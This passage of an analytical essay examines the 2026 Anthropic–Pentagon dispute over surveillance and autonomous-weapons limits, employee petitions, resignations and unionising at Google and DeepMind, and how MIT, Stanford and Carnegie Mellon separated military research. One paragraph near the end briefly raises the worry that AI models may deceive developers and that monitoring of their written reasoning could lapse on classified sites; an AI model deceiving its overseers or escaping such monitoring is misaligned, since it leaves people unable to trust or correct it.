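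Anthropic can reply that it restricts only its own product and that the Pentagon can buy from other companies. This reply holds as long as some suppliers don't impose the same limit. If every capable company adopted it, the limit would operate much like a law that nobody had voted for. Anthropic also applied its argument narrowly. It supports lawful foreign intelligence, although AI can assemble a foreigner's records just as easily and American law protects foreigners less.

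The reliability argument is easier to test, at least in principle. Amodei wrote that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them, but the Pentagon did not accept. Its defenders could say that the user of a weapon should judge whether it works, and that Amodei gave no error rate at which Anthropic would lift its ban. But the Pentagon had recently halved its independent testing office, and a developer usually knows more than its customer about how a model fails. Poor reliability is a good reason for a temporary limit with a stated test for ending it, but a weaker reason for a ban without one.

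Few people dispute that a seller may decline to sell. Lin and Amodei both said that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, contrasts the designation with ending the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. The real challenge to a seller's right to decline was Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its safeguards.

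*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) argues that the Constitution forbids the government from compelling Anthropic in this way. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding websites that conflicted with her beliefs. Özden argues that Anthropic would have had to create new Claude models that would carry out mass surveillance and run autonomous weapons to give the Pentagon what it wanted. This argument depends on treating the training of a model as a form of expression. It also assumes that the Pentagon needed new models, when it explicitly demanded that Anthropic remove two limits that existed only in its contract terms. However, if Claude's training made it refuse the newly permitted work, the Pentagon would probably have asked for a new model next.

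### Whether taking part gives a laboratory influence

A common argument for defence work is that the military will use AI anyway, so careful laboratories should take part and make that use more careful. Anthropic is a good test of this argument because it took part early. It says it was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks and the first to build custom models for national security customers. Amodei also thinks defending democracies with AI is worthwhile in itself, so influence was not the company's only reason for taking part.

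Anthropic's gain was that, for about two years, the Pentagon used a leading AI model under terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, and seems not to have minded. Lin found that, outside the talks over the limits, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. But Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so nobody outside the government can say whether users obeyed the terms.

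There is little sign that Anthropic influenced the Pentagon beyond the contract. The Pentagon ignored Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability. When an Anthropic executive reportedly asked about Claude's role in an operation, the Pentagon used the question as evidence against the company. A laboratory that works with the military to encourage caution should at least be able to ask how its product is being used.

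The Pentagon also influenced Anthropic. In 2024 the company's first exceptions for government covered foreign intelligence analysis. By January 2026 its military terms included offensive cyber operations, and during the negotiations it offered to give up most of the remaining restrictions. Each step may have been sensible, and Anthropic might have taken some of them for other customers. But a laboratory that wants to keep working with the military has a reason to concede whatever it can, and the last two limits were the only ones Anthropic refused to give up.

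Anthropic's refusal put far more revenue at risk than the contract itself. The company told Lin's court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the $200 million ceiling of its prototype agreement. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

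Anthropic had an incentive to give the court a high estimate, and the figure assumes that all the government's measures stay in force, although Lin blocked the broadest of them. The judges in Washington declined to suspend the designation in April, describing only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But customers may leave even where the law lets them stay. After the September ruling, lawyers advised contractors in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Michael had already insisted that Anthropic was "still" a designated risk despite a judge's ruling to the contrary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply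 chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

Income from other customers gives a laboratory only partial protection when it refuses a military one. Much of Anthropic's commercial revenue came from companies that also sell to the government, which could put pressure on them. A small laboratory with few customers outside the defence industry might not have survived the same treatment.

Rivals quickly accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms, but replacing Anthropic in practice was slow, and the Pentagon was still removing Claude in September. If a supplier is so easy to replace that its refusal achieves nothing, it cannot have had much influence by staying either. The argument for taking part therefore requires a laboratory that the military would find hard to do without.

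Refusing may also have affected the contracts that rivals signed. Three days after its deal, OpenAI announced a clause against using purchased data to spy on Americans, the practice Amodei had described in his refusal. OpenAI was facing public criticism at the time, so the clause cannot be credited to Anthropic alone. But the public learned from the dispute what to look for in the next company's contract, which it had not learned from two years of quiet cooperation.

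The government's behaviour suggests that capability matters more than presence. On 7 April, a month after the designation, Anthropic announced that it would make its new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity work. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, a Pentagon intelligence agency, soon began deploying it, and Amodei discussed further collaboration with White House officials. Anthropic kept the government's interest because it had something the government wanted, but there is no sign that this won it any concession on surveillance or weapons.

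A laboratory in a defence partnership gets much of its influence from being able to leave, and the September ruling makes leaving riskier. As Henderson warned in her dissent, whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A laboratory that has never supplied the Pentagon can still turn it down with little risk, but one that joins planning to leave if the terms get worse must now persuade the Pentagon that it would accept losing other customers too.

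## Dissent by staff: petition, refusal and resignation

Employees who object to a defence contract can argue for better terms or leave, much the same choice that Anthropic had with the Pentagon. The usual names for these options come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation, and voice means trying to change it from within, through anything from a word with a manager to a public petition. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people put off leaving. Hirschman thought it could strengthen voice, because managers have reason to listen to someone who wants to stay but might go. He also noticed that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which deprives it of its best critics.

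Another important option in defence work is to stay but decline a particular task. A manager can usually do without one engineer who won't help with a targeting tool. But if only three people in the company know how to build it and all three decline, the project stops.

Contract terms can satisfy staff who object to a particular use of their work, but not staff who object to the customer. An engineer who objects to letting software choose targets may be happy to help the same army maintain its lorries. One who objects to the army itself, perhaps because she thinks it is fighting an unjust war, won't want to sell it payroll software either.

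### Scientists against missile defence

On 4 March 1969, scientists and students at MIT stopped their research for a day to discuss the military uses of science. About fifty professors had signed a statement supporting the idea, and their group became the Union of Concerned Scientists. In the statement, they opposed particular projects, including a planned anti-missile system and chemical and biological weapons. They called for research to shift from military technology to environmental and social problems, but did not ask MIT to give up Pentagon funding.

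The one-day research stoppage at MIT in March 1969 put little pressure on sponsors because everyone knew it would end the next morning. Its most lasting result was the Union of Concerned Scientists, which still exists and gave scientists a way to argue about weapons without going through their employers. Student protests continued that year and focused increasingly on MIT's own weapons laboratory, which the university decided in 1970 to divest.

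President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles in 1983, and the resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), offered research contracts to universities. In 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge not to seek or accept SDI funds. Several thousand professors and graduate students signed it, including more than half the faculty of the leading US physics departments.

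If one researcher refuses a grant, somebody else will take it. A joint pledge is meant to prevent this, but it works only if nearly everyone who could do the research signs, and the SDI office still had plenty of applicants. Physicists whose subject was useless for missile defence also gave up nothing by signing. The pledge probably harmed SDI's reputation more than its research, because it showed that many of the country's best physicists opposed a programme that needed scientific credibility.

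David Parnas, a software engineer who had advised the Navy for years and did not oppose defence work, joined an SDI advisory panel on computing in 1985. The panel paid $1,000 a day, but he soon resigned. He argued that nobody could ever trust the software, because it would have to work the first time, in a nuclear war, against missiles and decoys whose behaviour its designers could only guess, and no test could reproduce those conditions. Other members of the panel replied that a more decentralised design would make the problem manageable.

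Parnas also wrote that some colleagues privately agreed the system would never do what Reagan wanted, but thought the money would pay for good research. His resignation mattered partly because they stayed silent. It gave the public an insider's judgment, and he published technical reasons that other engineers could check. Nobody ever built the defence Reagan described, but its cost, its technical difficulty and the end of the Cold War could explain that even if Parnas had no influence.

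### Project Maven

Concern about Project Maven spread through Google after an engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, wrote about it in an internal blog post, according to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. Many engineers feared that the military would use their software to pick people to kill. In a 2018 protest letter, quoted in In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, staff wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked it to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology".

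Fortune (2018) reported that more than 3,000 employees had signed the letter by April and that about a dozen were resigning by mid-May. Google replied that the contract was only a test on unclassified images and that the software flagged images for people to review, "for non-offensive uses only". That reply addressed how the software would be used, but the letter had asked Google to stay out of war altogether, so even employees who believed the reply had reason to remain dissatisfied.

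According to press reports that June, several senior engineers in Google's cloud division had declined to build an "air gap", which isolates a system from the public internet. Google needed it to win classified contracts, and postponed the work. Unlike the petitioners, these engineers were withholding something the company needed, and few companies could easily replace them.

Google let the Maven contract lapse in 2019 and published its pledge on weapons and surveillance. It also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit the new principles and because it lacked some of the required security certifications. The staff protests therefore don't fully explain the withdrawal.

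The Pentagon continued Maven, with Palantir taking over much of the work. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of the project. Employees who wanted no part in drone warfare got what they asked for, at least for some years, but the military still used AI in this way, which some employees had hoped to prevent.

### Dismissals over work for Israel

Google was much less patient with protests over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which it and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California, and police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 50 in all, by the organisers' count. Google said the protesters had obstructed their colleagues, but the organisers said some of those dismissed had only been watching. Google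 also said Nimbus was not for highly sensitive or military work. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes Nimbus as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

At Microsoft, Hossam Nasr helped start a group called No Azure for Apartheid, named after the company's cloud service. In These Times, which is openly sympathetic to the protesters, reports that he organised a vigil on the company's campus in October 2024 for people killed in Gaza, and that Microsoft dismissed him by phone the next day. In 2025 Microsoft dismissed more employees after they interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. The company said they had broken its conduct rules.

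In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some of its cloud and AI services. The Guardian had reported in August that the unit was using Azure to store a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians, so it could act against that use and keep the rest of its Israeli business, although the protesters had wanted it to drop the customer.

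Microsoft credited The Guardian's reporting rather than the protests. That reporting relied partly on leaked company documents and sources inside Microsoft. Some employees may therefore have achieved more by leaking than their colleagues did by occupying an office, though staff on a classified contract can't safely leak.

### The campaign inside Google in 2026

According to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's main AI laboratory, objected in January to the company having the Department of Homeland Security as a customer, after the department's officers killed at least two people. He soon turned to trying to prevent a Pentagon deal without limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He reasoned that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but that it might if a few people it couldn't replace were ready to go.

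Turner thought Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, might be able to stop such a deal on his own. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner and some friends gathered about 250 signatures within a day or two on a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop the deal. Turner preferred to rely on Dean rather than build a large group of senior staff, because management could break up a group by offering a few of its members big retention bonuses. The rest would no longer know who was still committed, and each would doubt that resigning alone could achieve anything.

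Employees also cooperated across companies. In late February, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a joint open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. In March, AI researchers from both companies, including Dean and 17 others from Google DeepMind, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, the signatures added to some officials' worry that Google might accept a contract and then back out, as it had over Maven. The 2018 protests therefore still affected the Pentagon's view of Google eight years later, though not enough to stop the deal.

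Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal, which he hoped Dean would take to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It would have ruled out using bulk data to profile people not already under investigation, and AI targeting without appropriate human control. It would have allowed missile defence, logistics and most intelligence analysis. A seven-member panel would have advised on contracts, and the AI staff would have learned from a yearly report if management overruled it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked for the proposal to go to two senior policy staff. Turner says he never learned what they thought of it.

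Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reports that hundreds of Google employees sent Pichai a letter on 27 April asking him to refuse classified military work. About two-fifths of the signatories worked at Google DeepMind and another two-fifths in the cloud division, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. The signatories argued that Google could not see or limit what happened on networks cut off from the internet, and that the only sure way to avoid contributing to harm was to "reject any classified workloads".

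The signatories were worried about harmful uses, but nobody at Google could check for them, so they asked the company to turn down a whole class of work for the customer. Secrecy can thus make moderate objectors less willing to compromise. Turner thought this was the wrong limit but signed because he preferred it to having none.

Google signed the contract the same day. Nolan reports that its management told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. A researcher at the laboratory said that a memo on responsible AI and military partnerships never explicitly acknowledged the agreement. Management also described giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models, on industry-standard terms, as a responsible approach. Turner replied that the models probably run on isolated government servers, where Google could not check requests as it can for ordinary customers. He is guessing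 about the arrangement, but his guess fits what is known of classified networks.

Turner's theory about scarce staff remains untested. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because the contract contains no binding limits. But Pichai could have signed it despite such a threat, and Turner has chosen not to disclose what Dean told him.

### Why Google gave way in 2018 and not in 2026

More than 3,000 people signed the petition against Maven, and about 1,000 signed the letter of April 2026 after the deal. Google's parent company had roughly 85,000 employees in 2018 and 190,000 by 2026, so the share who signed fell from about 3.5% to 0.5%. The drop doesn't show that fewer people objected. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said that many colleagues didn't know about the letter or even the contract, because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating one.

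A former Google engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that organising had become harder for several reasons. Layoffs have made technology workers easier to intimidate, and after Maven Google closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, the kinds of channels through which the first protest had spread.

But giving in to staff had also become riskier. Maven was a small contract, and the government did not punish Google for leaving it. By April 2026 the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing "any lawful use" terms, and several of Google's rivals had accepted them. Even if the staff had been as strong as in 2018, Pichai might reasonably have feared the Pentagon more. This explanation also fits the timing better than layoffs do, because Google withdrew from the drone-swarm contest, following an ethics review, in February 2026, long after the layoffs began.

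Google's official reason for leaving the contest was a lack of "resourcing", according to records that Bloomberg reviewed. If a company gives way to an internal objection but cites another reason, outsiders won't count the case as a success for dissent. The public record therefore probably makes quiet persuasion look less effective than it is, and petitions more important than they are.

Public attention helped more at OpenAI. Nolan describes staff protests, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation after the company's February deal with the Pentagon. Within days OpenAI announced the extra wording on surveillance. Its staff had the support of customers who could easily switch to another chatbot. Google's staff lacked that support, and Google's later deal attracted less criticism. OpenAI was also asking the Pentagon to clarify an agreement it had already accepted, a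 much easier request than asking to be released from it.

### Resignations and the right to criticise

René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android at Google, announced his resignation in June 2026. He wrote that he was a pacifist who would not work for militaries "engaging in offensive warfare", though he thought strictly defensive work was somewhat different, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has 'Lost Its Moral Compass'*. He objected partly to the type of customer, so a ban on autonomous weapons alone would not have satisfied him. Turner had also left over the deal, and wrote that Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew who had.

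Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, also resigned in October. She had joined Google DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. Biddle recounts that she stopped work the day after news of the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter, she objected to more than the military contracts, saying she no longer believed the company's technology would do more good than harm. Google could hardly have met this objection without changing most of its business, whereas changes to its contract could have met some of Turner's.

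These resignations were also a form of voice, since all three people published their reasons. When staff leave without explanation, outsiders don't learn why, and managers can put it down to pay or tiredness. According to Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Liguori also revealed that her employment contract barred staff for life from sharing negative opinions about Google DeepMind. If the company enforced such a clause, anyone who left over a military contract would have to keep quiet about the reason, even if it involved nothing classified.

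Google said that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new staff, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). People on older contracts still had to rely on the company's goodwill, and researchers demanded that it change those contracts too. By December, Steinhorn reports, Google was looking to change them. Liguori's publicity seems to have achieved this fairly quickly, perhaps because the change required little of Google and no customer opposed it.

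### The union at Google DeepMind

Staff in London have tried to give their objections more legal weight by unionising. On 5 May 2026 they asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) quotes the CWU as saying that staff wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. They also wanted Google to restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance.

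The 98% support reported by the CWU came from a vote of its own members at the laboratory, according to Computer Weekly. People who join a union during a campaign against military contracts are likely to oppose those contracts, so the vote is weak evidence of what other staff think. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize" and that it valued constructive dialogue with employees. It later declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

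At the start of December about 1,200 employees were due to vote on union recognition. The union needs more votes in favour than against, and its organisers hope that over half the staff will take part. They want an agreement that lets people decline projects on ethical grounds, especially work on technology for automated killing or surveillance. Steinhorn reports that management believes a union may bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay.

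British law gives management some support. When a union wins recognition through the statutory procedure, the employer has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but over other subjects only if it agrees to. Strike law may help staff slightly more. In 1977 BBC technicians threatened to block the broadcast of a football final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, so the law did not protect their action. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the answer might have been different if the technicians had asked for a term in their contracts excusing them from such broadcasts.

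Parliament has since narrowed the definition of a trade dispute, and a modern court might not follow his suggestion. If it did, a demand for the right to decline military projects would have a stronger legal basis than a demand that Google stop supplying the military. The right to decline is narrower, but it might still have a large effect if enough specialists used it.

The organisers and Liguori, who are Steinhorn's sources, think the laboratory's researchers are hard enough to replace that Google couldn't withstand a strike. They have an interest in saying so, but Google DeepMind has avoided layoffs for years, which suggests that it is keen to keep its staff. The researchers' advantage may not last, and the organisers want to act before the company can claim that AI can do their jobs. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google agreed in November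 to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices after a new law gave unions a right of access to workplaces.

### Staff who favour defence work

Petitions record only the opinions of people who sign them. Surveys from before the current contracts suggest that most AI professionals do not object to the military as such. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed professionals in the American AI industry for a 2020 report called *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* Most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, and they were more willing when the project had a humanitarian purpose.

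Baobao Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2021 study of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They were overwhelmingly against their peers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but much less opposed to other military work, particularly logistics. Both surveys asked about projects whose purpose the respondent knew, but a contract for "any lawful use" covers both logistics and targeting, and an engineer who improves a general-purpose model can't choose which one her work supports. People who told a surveyor they would accept some military work might therefore object to the 2026 contracts without having changed their minds.

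Some staff find military problems interesting, as the words "cool projects" suggest. Others think that democracies need good weapons and that engineers protected by an army should be willing to help it. Hassabis made a version of this argument for Google in an interview that Turner quotes. He said that the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and that companies therefore needed to work with governments.

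Turner objects that this justifies working with the Pentagon but not accepting all its demands, since Google could have supplied missile defence and refused autonomous targeting. A supporter of the deal could answer that Anthropic had just tried to keep two narrow limits and was excluded. By April, the realistic choice may have been between the Pentagon's terms and no contract. In that case, whether Google should have signed depends on how much good its models do in military use and how likely the harmful uses are. Secrecy makes both hard for staff to judge.

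Protests can also be reasonably criticised for letting a few hundred people with rare skills try to impose their politics on a much larger workforce and an elected government. This criticism is strongest against Turner's plan to work through one irreplaceable executive. It hardly applies to someone who only wants to be excused from a project, because her colleagues remain free to work on it.

### Who stays

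Dissent in a laboratory can fade even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 30 of 100 researchers object to military work. If ten of them leave, the share of objectors falls from 30% to 22%. If the laboratory then hires ten people who are comfortable with such work, the share falls to 20%. A manager who surveyed the staff before and after might conclude that some objectors had changed their minds.

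Few people are known to have left Google over the Pentagon deal, so resignations alone cannot yet have changed opinion there much. Recruitment may matter more. DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on the understanding that nobody would use its technology for military purposes, and that promise probably attracted people who cared about it. People who join in 2027 will know about the classified contract. As earlier recruits leave, the laboratory could become steadily more willing to do defence work, even if nobody resigns in protest.

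Staff who stay to use their influence may also object less effectively over time. Hassabis told a biographer that after failing to win DeepMind a separate legal structure, he chose to build trust with Google instead, because someone "at the table" can help to decide when a safety issue comes up. Turner asks what this approach has achieved, given the weak limits in the April contract. Those limits don't prove that it achieved nothing, because Hassabis may have prevented something worse that outsiders don't know about.

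Hirschman described what happened to officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and gave them a recognised role as doubters. This eased the doubters' consciences and let the government feel it had heard the other side, but their arguments became less persuasive because they were predictable. Hirschman thought they would have had more influence if they had been willing to resign. An AI company's ethics panel could end up in the same position if management always listens politely and its members never resign.

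A laboratory's safety work may suffer as well. Turner was a safety researcher, and one of his objections to the contract concerned losing control of AI. Developers check whether a model is deceiving them partly by reading its written reasoning, and he feared that a classified military site would have nobody trained to do this. If the people who worry most about such risks are also the most likely to leave over a defence contract, the safety team will shrink without management moving anyone off it. A headcount wouldn't reveal the loss if the laboratory filled the posts. An outsider would need to know who had left and why, and whether their replacements raised the same concerns.

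## Separating military work from the rest of the organisation

A laboratory that wants to keep both a military customer and the staff who object to it can try to shield the rest of the organisation by moving the military work into a separate unit or out of the organisation altogether. American universities tried several versions of this during and after the Vietnam War, and enough time has passed to see how they turned out.

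### Four kinds of separation

The mildest kind of separation is a ban on classified research. It is meant to let professors and students publish what they find and discuss it with anyone, but it does little to change what they research. A professor could still design a better gunsight, provided she was free to publish the design.

A distinct unit for military work has its own staff, buildings and rules but the same parent organisation. It should protect disclosure in the rest of the organisation. It should also protect the research agenda there, because the military's deadlines and deliverables apply only to the unit. Dissent is easier as well, since people who object to military work can move to another part of the organisation without resigning.

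In a full divestment, the parent sells the unit or gives it up. This mainly helps the parent keep its commitments, such as a university's promise not to develop weapons. University leaders also hope that it will end the protests. However, the parent loses its say over what the former unit does.

The strictest kind of separation is a ban on all military work, though someone still has to decide what counts as military. The ban aims to protect all four things at once. The laboratory has no military funder to steer its research towards weapons or impose military secrecy, and staff have no military contract to object to.

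### MIT's decision

In 1969 MIT ran two large laboratories that did military work. Lincoln Laboratory had been founded for air defence, and the Instrumentation Laboratory designed guidance systems under its founder, Charles Stark Draper. *Draper at 25*, the Instrumentation Laboratory's own history (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), reports that it employed more than 2,000 people at the peak of the Apollo programme, half of them on NASA contracts. Protesters focused on the laboratory's work for the Navy on Poseidon, a submarine missile that could carry several nuclear warheads to different targets.

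After the research stoppage of 4 March, students and staff demanded a halt to all weapons research. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, refused, but appointed a panel under William Pounds, the dean of the management school. Many of the student activists wanted MIT to keep the laboratories and turn them to peaceful work, which it could do only as their owner. The Pounds Panel largely agreed and recommended keeping both laboratories, with a better balance of military and civilian research, less secrecy and a standing committee to advise on weapons projects.

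The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that Johnson doubted MIT could find enough civilian funding to support civilian work at the laboratories. Without it, he said, MIT might have to cut its ties with them completely. Draper did not object to a new laboratory for urban problems, but asked, "why tear down what we've already built up?" (The Harvard Crimson, *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy*, 1969). He expected the lack of civilian funding to drive some researchers away.

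The panel also had trouble deciding which projects were improper. Time's *Universities* reported that every member objected to Poseidon, which had gone beyond basic research, but that the panel split over vertical-takeoff aircraft. The majority defended this work because the aircraft could speed up travel between cities and were far from production. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the aircraft's main use would be "repressing domestic insurgency" abroad.

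MIT's governing committee chose a test based on the stage of development. MIT would accept no new work on systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons", but would continue to advance technology with defence applications. In May 1970, after a trial year, Johnson announced that Lincoln met this test and that the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed after Draper, did not. MIT's vice president for research described Lincoln's research as "not so close to the hardware" in The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*. The Draper Laboratory became an independent non-profit corporation on 1 July 1973.

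Classifying research by its stage of development was fairly easy, but the stage is a poor guide to how much harm the research may do. A new method of tracking aircraft could be used in a dozen weapons, while the final engineering of a missile affects only that missile.

### Draper and Lincoln afterwards

Draper's weapons work continued without a break. In 1971, while the laboratory was still formally a division of MIT, the Navy gave it overall responsibility for the guidance system of Trident I, the successor to Poseidon. The laboratory later worked on Trident II and on the Air Force's MX, a missile accurate enough to attack an opponent's nuclear forces. Morgan and colleagues write that the divestment left Draper "free to pursue" its missile work for the Navy.

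They also report that Draper's staff and revenue grew through the 1970s and into the 1980s, although some had predicted it would not survive. Draper shrank only when the Cold War ended and Trident II development finished. It had slightly over 2,000 full-time employees in 1988 and 1,104 in 1995.

Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* reports that Draper's 1979 annual report described guidance for the Air Force's and Navy's strategic systems as the laboratory's "principal endeavor". Ten years earlier, half of its people had worked for NASA. Draper would have lost much of that work even if it had stayed part of MIT, because the Apollo programme was ending. The change is therefore weak evidence that leaving MIT made the laboratory more military.

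MIT lost its power to refuse Draper's projects when it divested the laboratory in 1973. During the trial year, a committee under the chemist John Sheehan had reviewed every research proposal from both laboratories, and its doubts had delayed Draper's bid for Trident I. The Navy might well have found another designer if MIT had kept Draper and turned Trident down, so it is hard to attribute any extra missiles to the divestment. But the divestment ended the only review of Draper's work by people outside the military who could stop it.

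People continued to move between MIT and Draper. Wiltshire found that a third of Draper's directors had ties to MIT and that more than 300 MIT students had worked, studied or done research at Draper in the previous year. MIT's catalogue offered students projects in "guidance control of aerospace and marine vehicles", while Draper's annual report listed the same work as Trident I and cruise missiles, so a student choosing from the catalogue would have had little idea of a project's purpose.

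Lincoln stayed with MIT and remained a defence laboratory. A committee set up in 1986 found that President Reagan's missile defence programme funded a large share of Lincoln's work but only a small share of campus research, according to MIT News. The encyclopedia article *MIT Lincoln Laboratory* gives the laboratory's 2024 budget as $1 billion and its staff as 4,500. The laboratory that MIT gave up also went on working mainly for the military, so ownership seems to have mattered much less than who the customer was.

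The separation protected open research on campus. *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), a report by an MIT faculty committee, found that the university had approved no exceptions since 1975 to its policy against classified research on campus. It recommended that MIT continue to keep classified research off campus, hold security clearances for professors who needed them, and use Lincoln or Draper for the classified part of their work. A professor could then keep an open laboratory on campus and do classified research nearby.

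### Stanford and its research institute

Stanford separated more completely from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which it had founded in 1946 to do research for businesses. SRI turned to the military when commercial clients did not cover its costs. *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993) reports that by 1969 SRI held $28.7 million in military contracts, compared with $16.4 million at the university. SRI's projects had included studies of chemical weapons and of counterinsurgency in Thailand.

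Most members of a committee of staff and students wanted Stanford to let the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) buy itself, with covenants against chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. A minority wanted the university to take control of SRI and convert it. Others thought the covenants too vague to enforce, and would have sold SRI for the best price and spent the money on something good. SRI's own employees had little sympathy for restrictions. In May 1969 the trustees decided to separate from SRI without restrictions, arguing that special limits would cripple a first-rate research organisation.

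Stanford gave up its control of SRI's military research but would still earn money from it, because SRI was to pay the university 1% of its revenue, up to a total of $25 million. At SRI's 1969 revenue of $58 million, this came to $580,000 a year, and paying the full amount would have taken 43 years.

A few weeks earlier, the faculty had also banned classified research on campus, where the electronics laboratories held about $2 million in contracts that broke the new rule. One of these laboratories closed, and 25 of its staff moved to SRI with $800,000 in contracts. Six others started their own businesses. The ban evidently moved a good part of the work to SRI, a couple of miles away. SRI kept growing after the separation, although INFORMS's *A History of Stanford Research Institute* notes that it had trouble keeping a steady income without an endowment.

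Stanford's ban on secret research did not end unclassified military research there or change the research agenda. In a course that began in late 1969, graduate students compiled a file on about a hundred Pentagon contracts at the university and asked the professors about them. The professors described broad scientific questions, while the Pentagon, describing the same projects, stressed a narrower set of military uses.

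The separations did not keep Pentagon money off campus for long either. Pentagon spending on basic research nationwide fell by nearly half in real terms between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, according to Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* (1981), an article hostile to military funding. The Mansfield Amendment and the politics of the war contributed more to that fall than the two universities' decisions did. From about 1976, Pentagon support for university research rose by nearly 70% in three years, and by 1980 MIT and Stanford were both competing for a share of a $200 million programme on computer chips. In 2024 MIT spent $135.1 million of Pentagon research money and Stanford $99.4 million, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*. MIT's figure must exclude nearly all of Lincoln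 Laboratory, whose budget was several times larger.

### Carnegie Mellon and the Crusher

Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon, keeps restricted research in separate units. Its *Policy on Restricted Research* (1988) bars ordinary departments from classified research and from any project that requires delaying publication by more than six months. "Semi-autonomous" units, which belong to no academic department, may do both. Professors can take part only as consultants or while on leave from their departments, and secret work does not count towards a promotion or a degree. The career rule may separate the two kinds of work as effectively as the ban itself, because a young professor who needs publications has a strong reason to stay in open research.

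The largest of these units is the Software Engineering Institute, which the Pentagon sponsors. PublicSource's *Whose drone is this?* (2018) reported that most of the university's Pentagon money went there. The institute's contract then averaged about $146 million a year, and the whole university had declared $172 million in direct Pentagon funding for 2017. The departments therefore probably depend on the military much less than the 42% suggests. The same is not true of the university's leaders, who would have to answer for the loss of the institute. Its latest contract, renewed in June 2025, is worth up to $1.5 billion over five years, according to ExecutiveGov's *Carnegie Mellon University Books $1.5B Contract for DOD R&D*.

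Under the 1988 policy, classified projects were expected to "never represent more than a small fraction" of any unit's research. Thirty years later, PublicSource described much of the institute's work as classified. A separate unit can depart far from its original terms if people in the departments rarely have to think about it.

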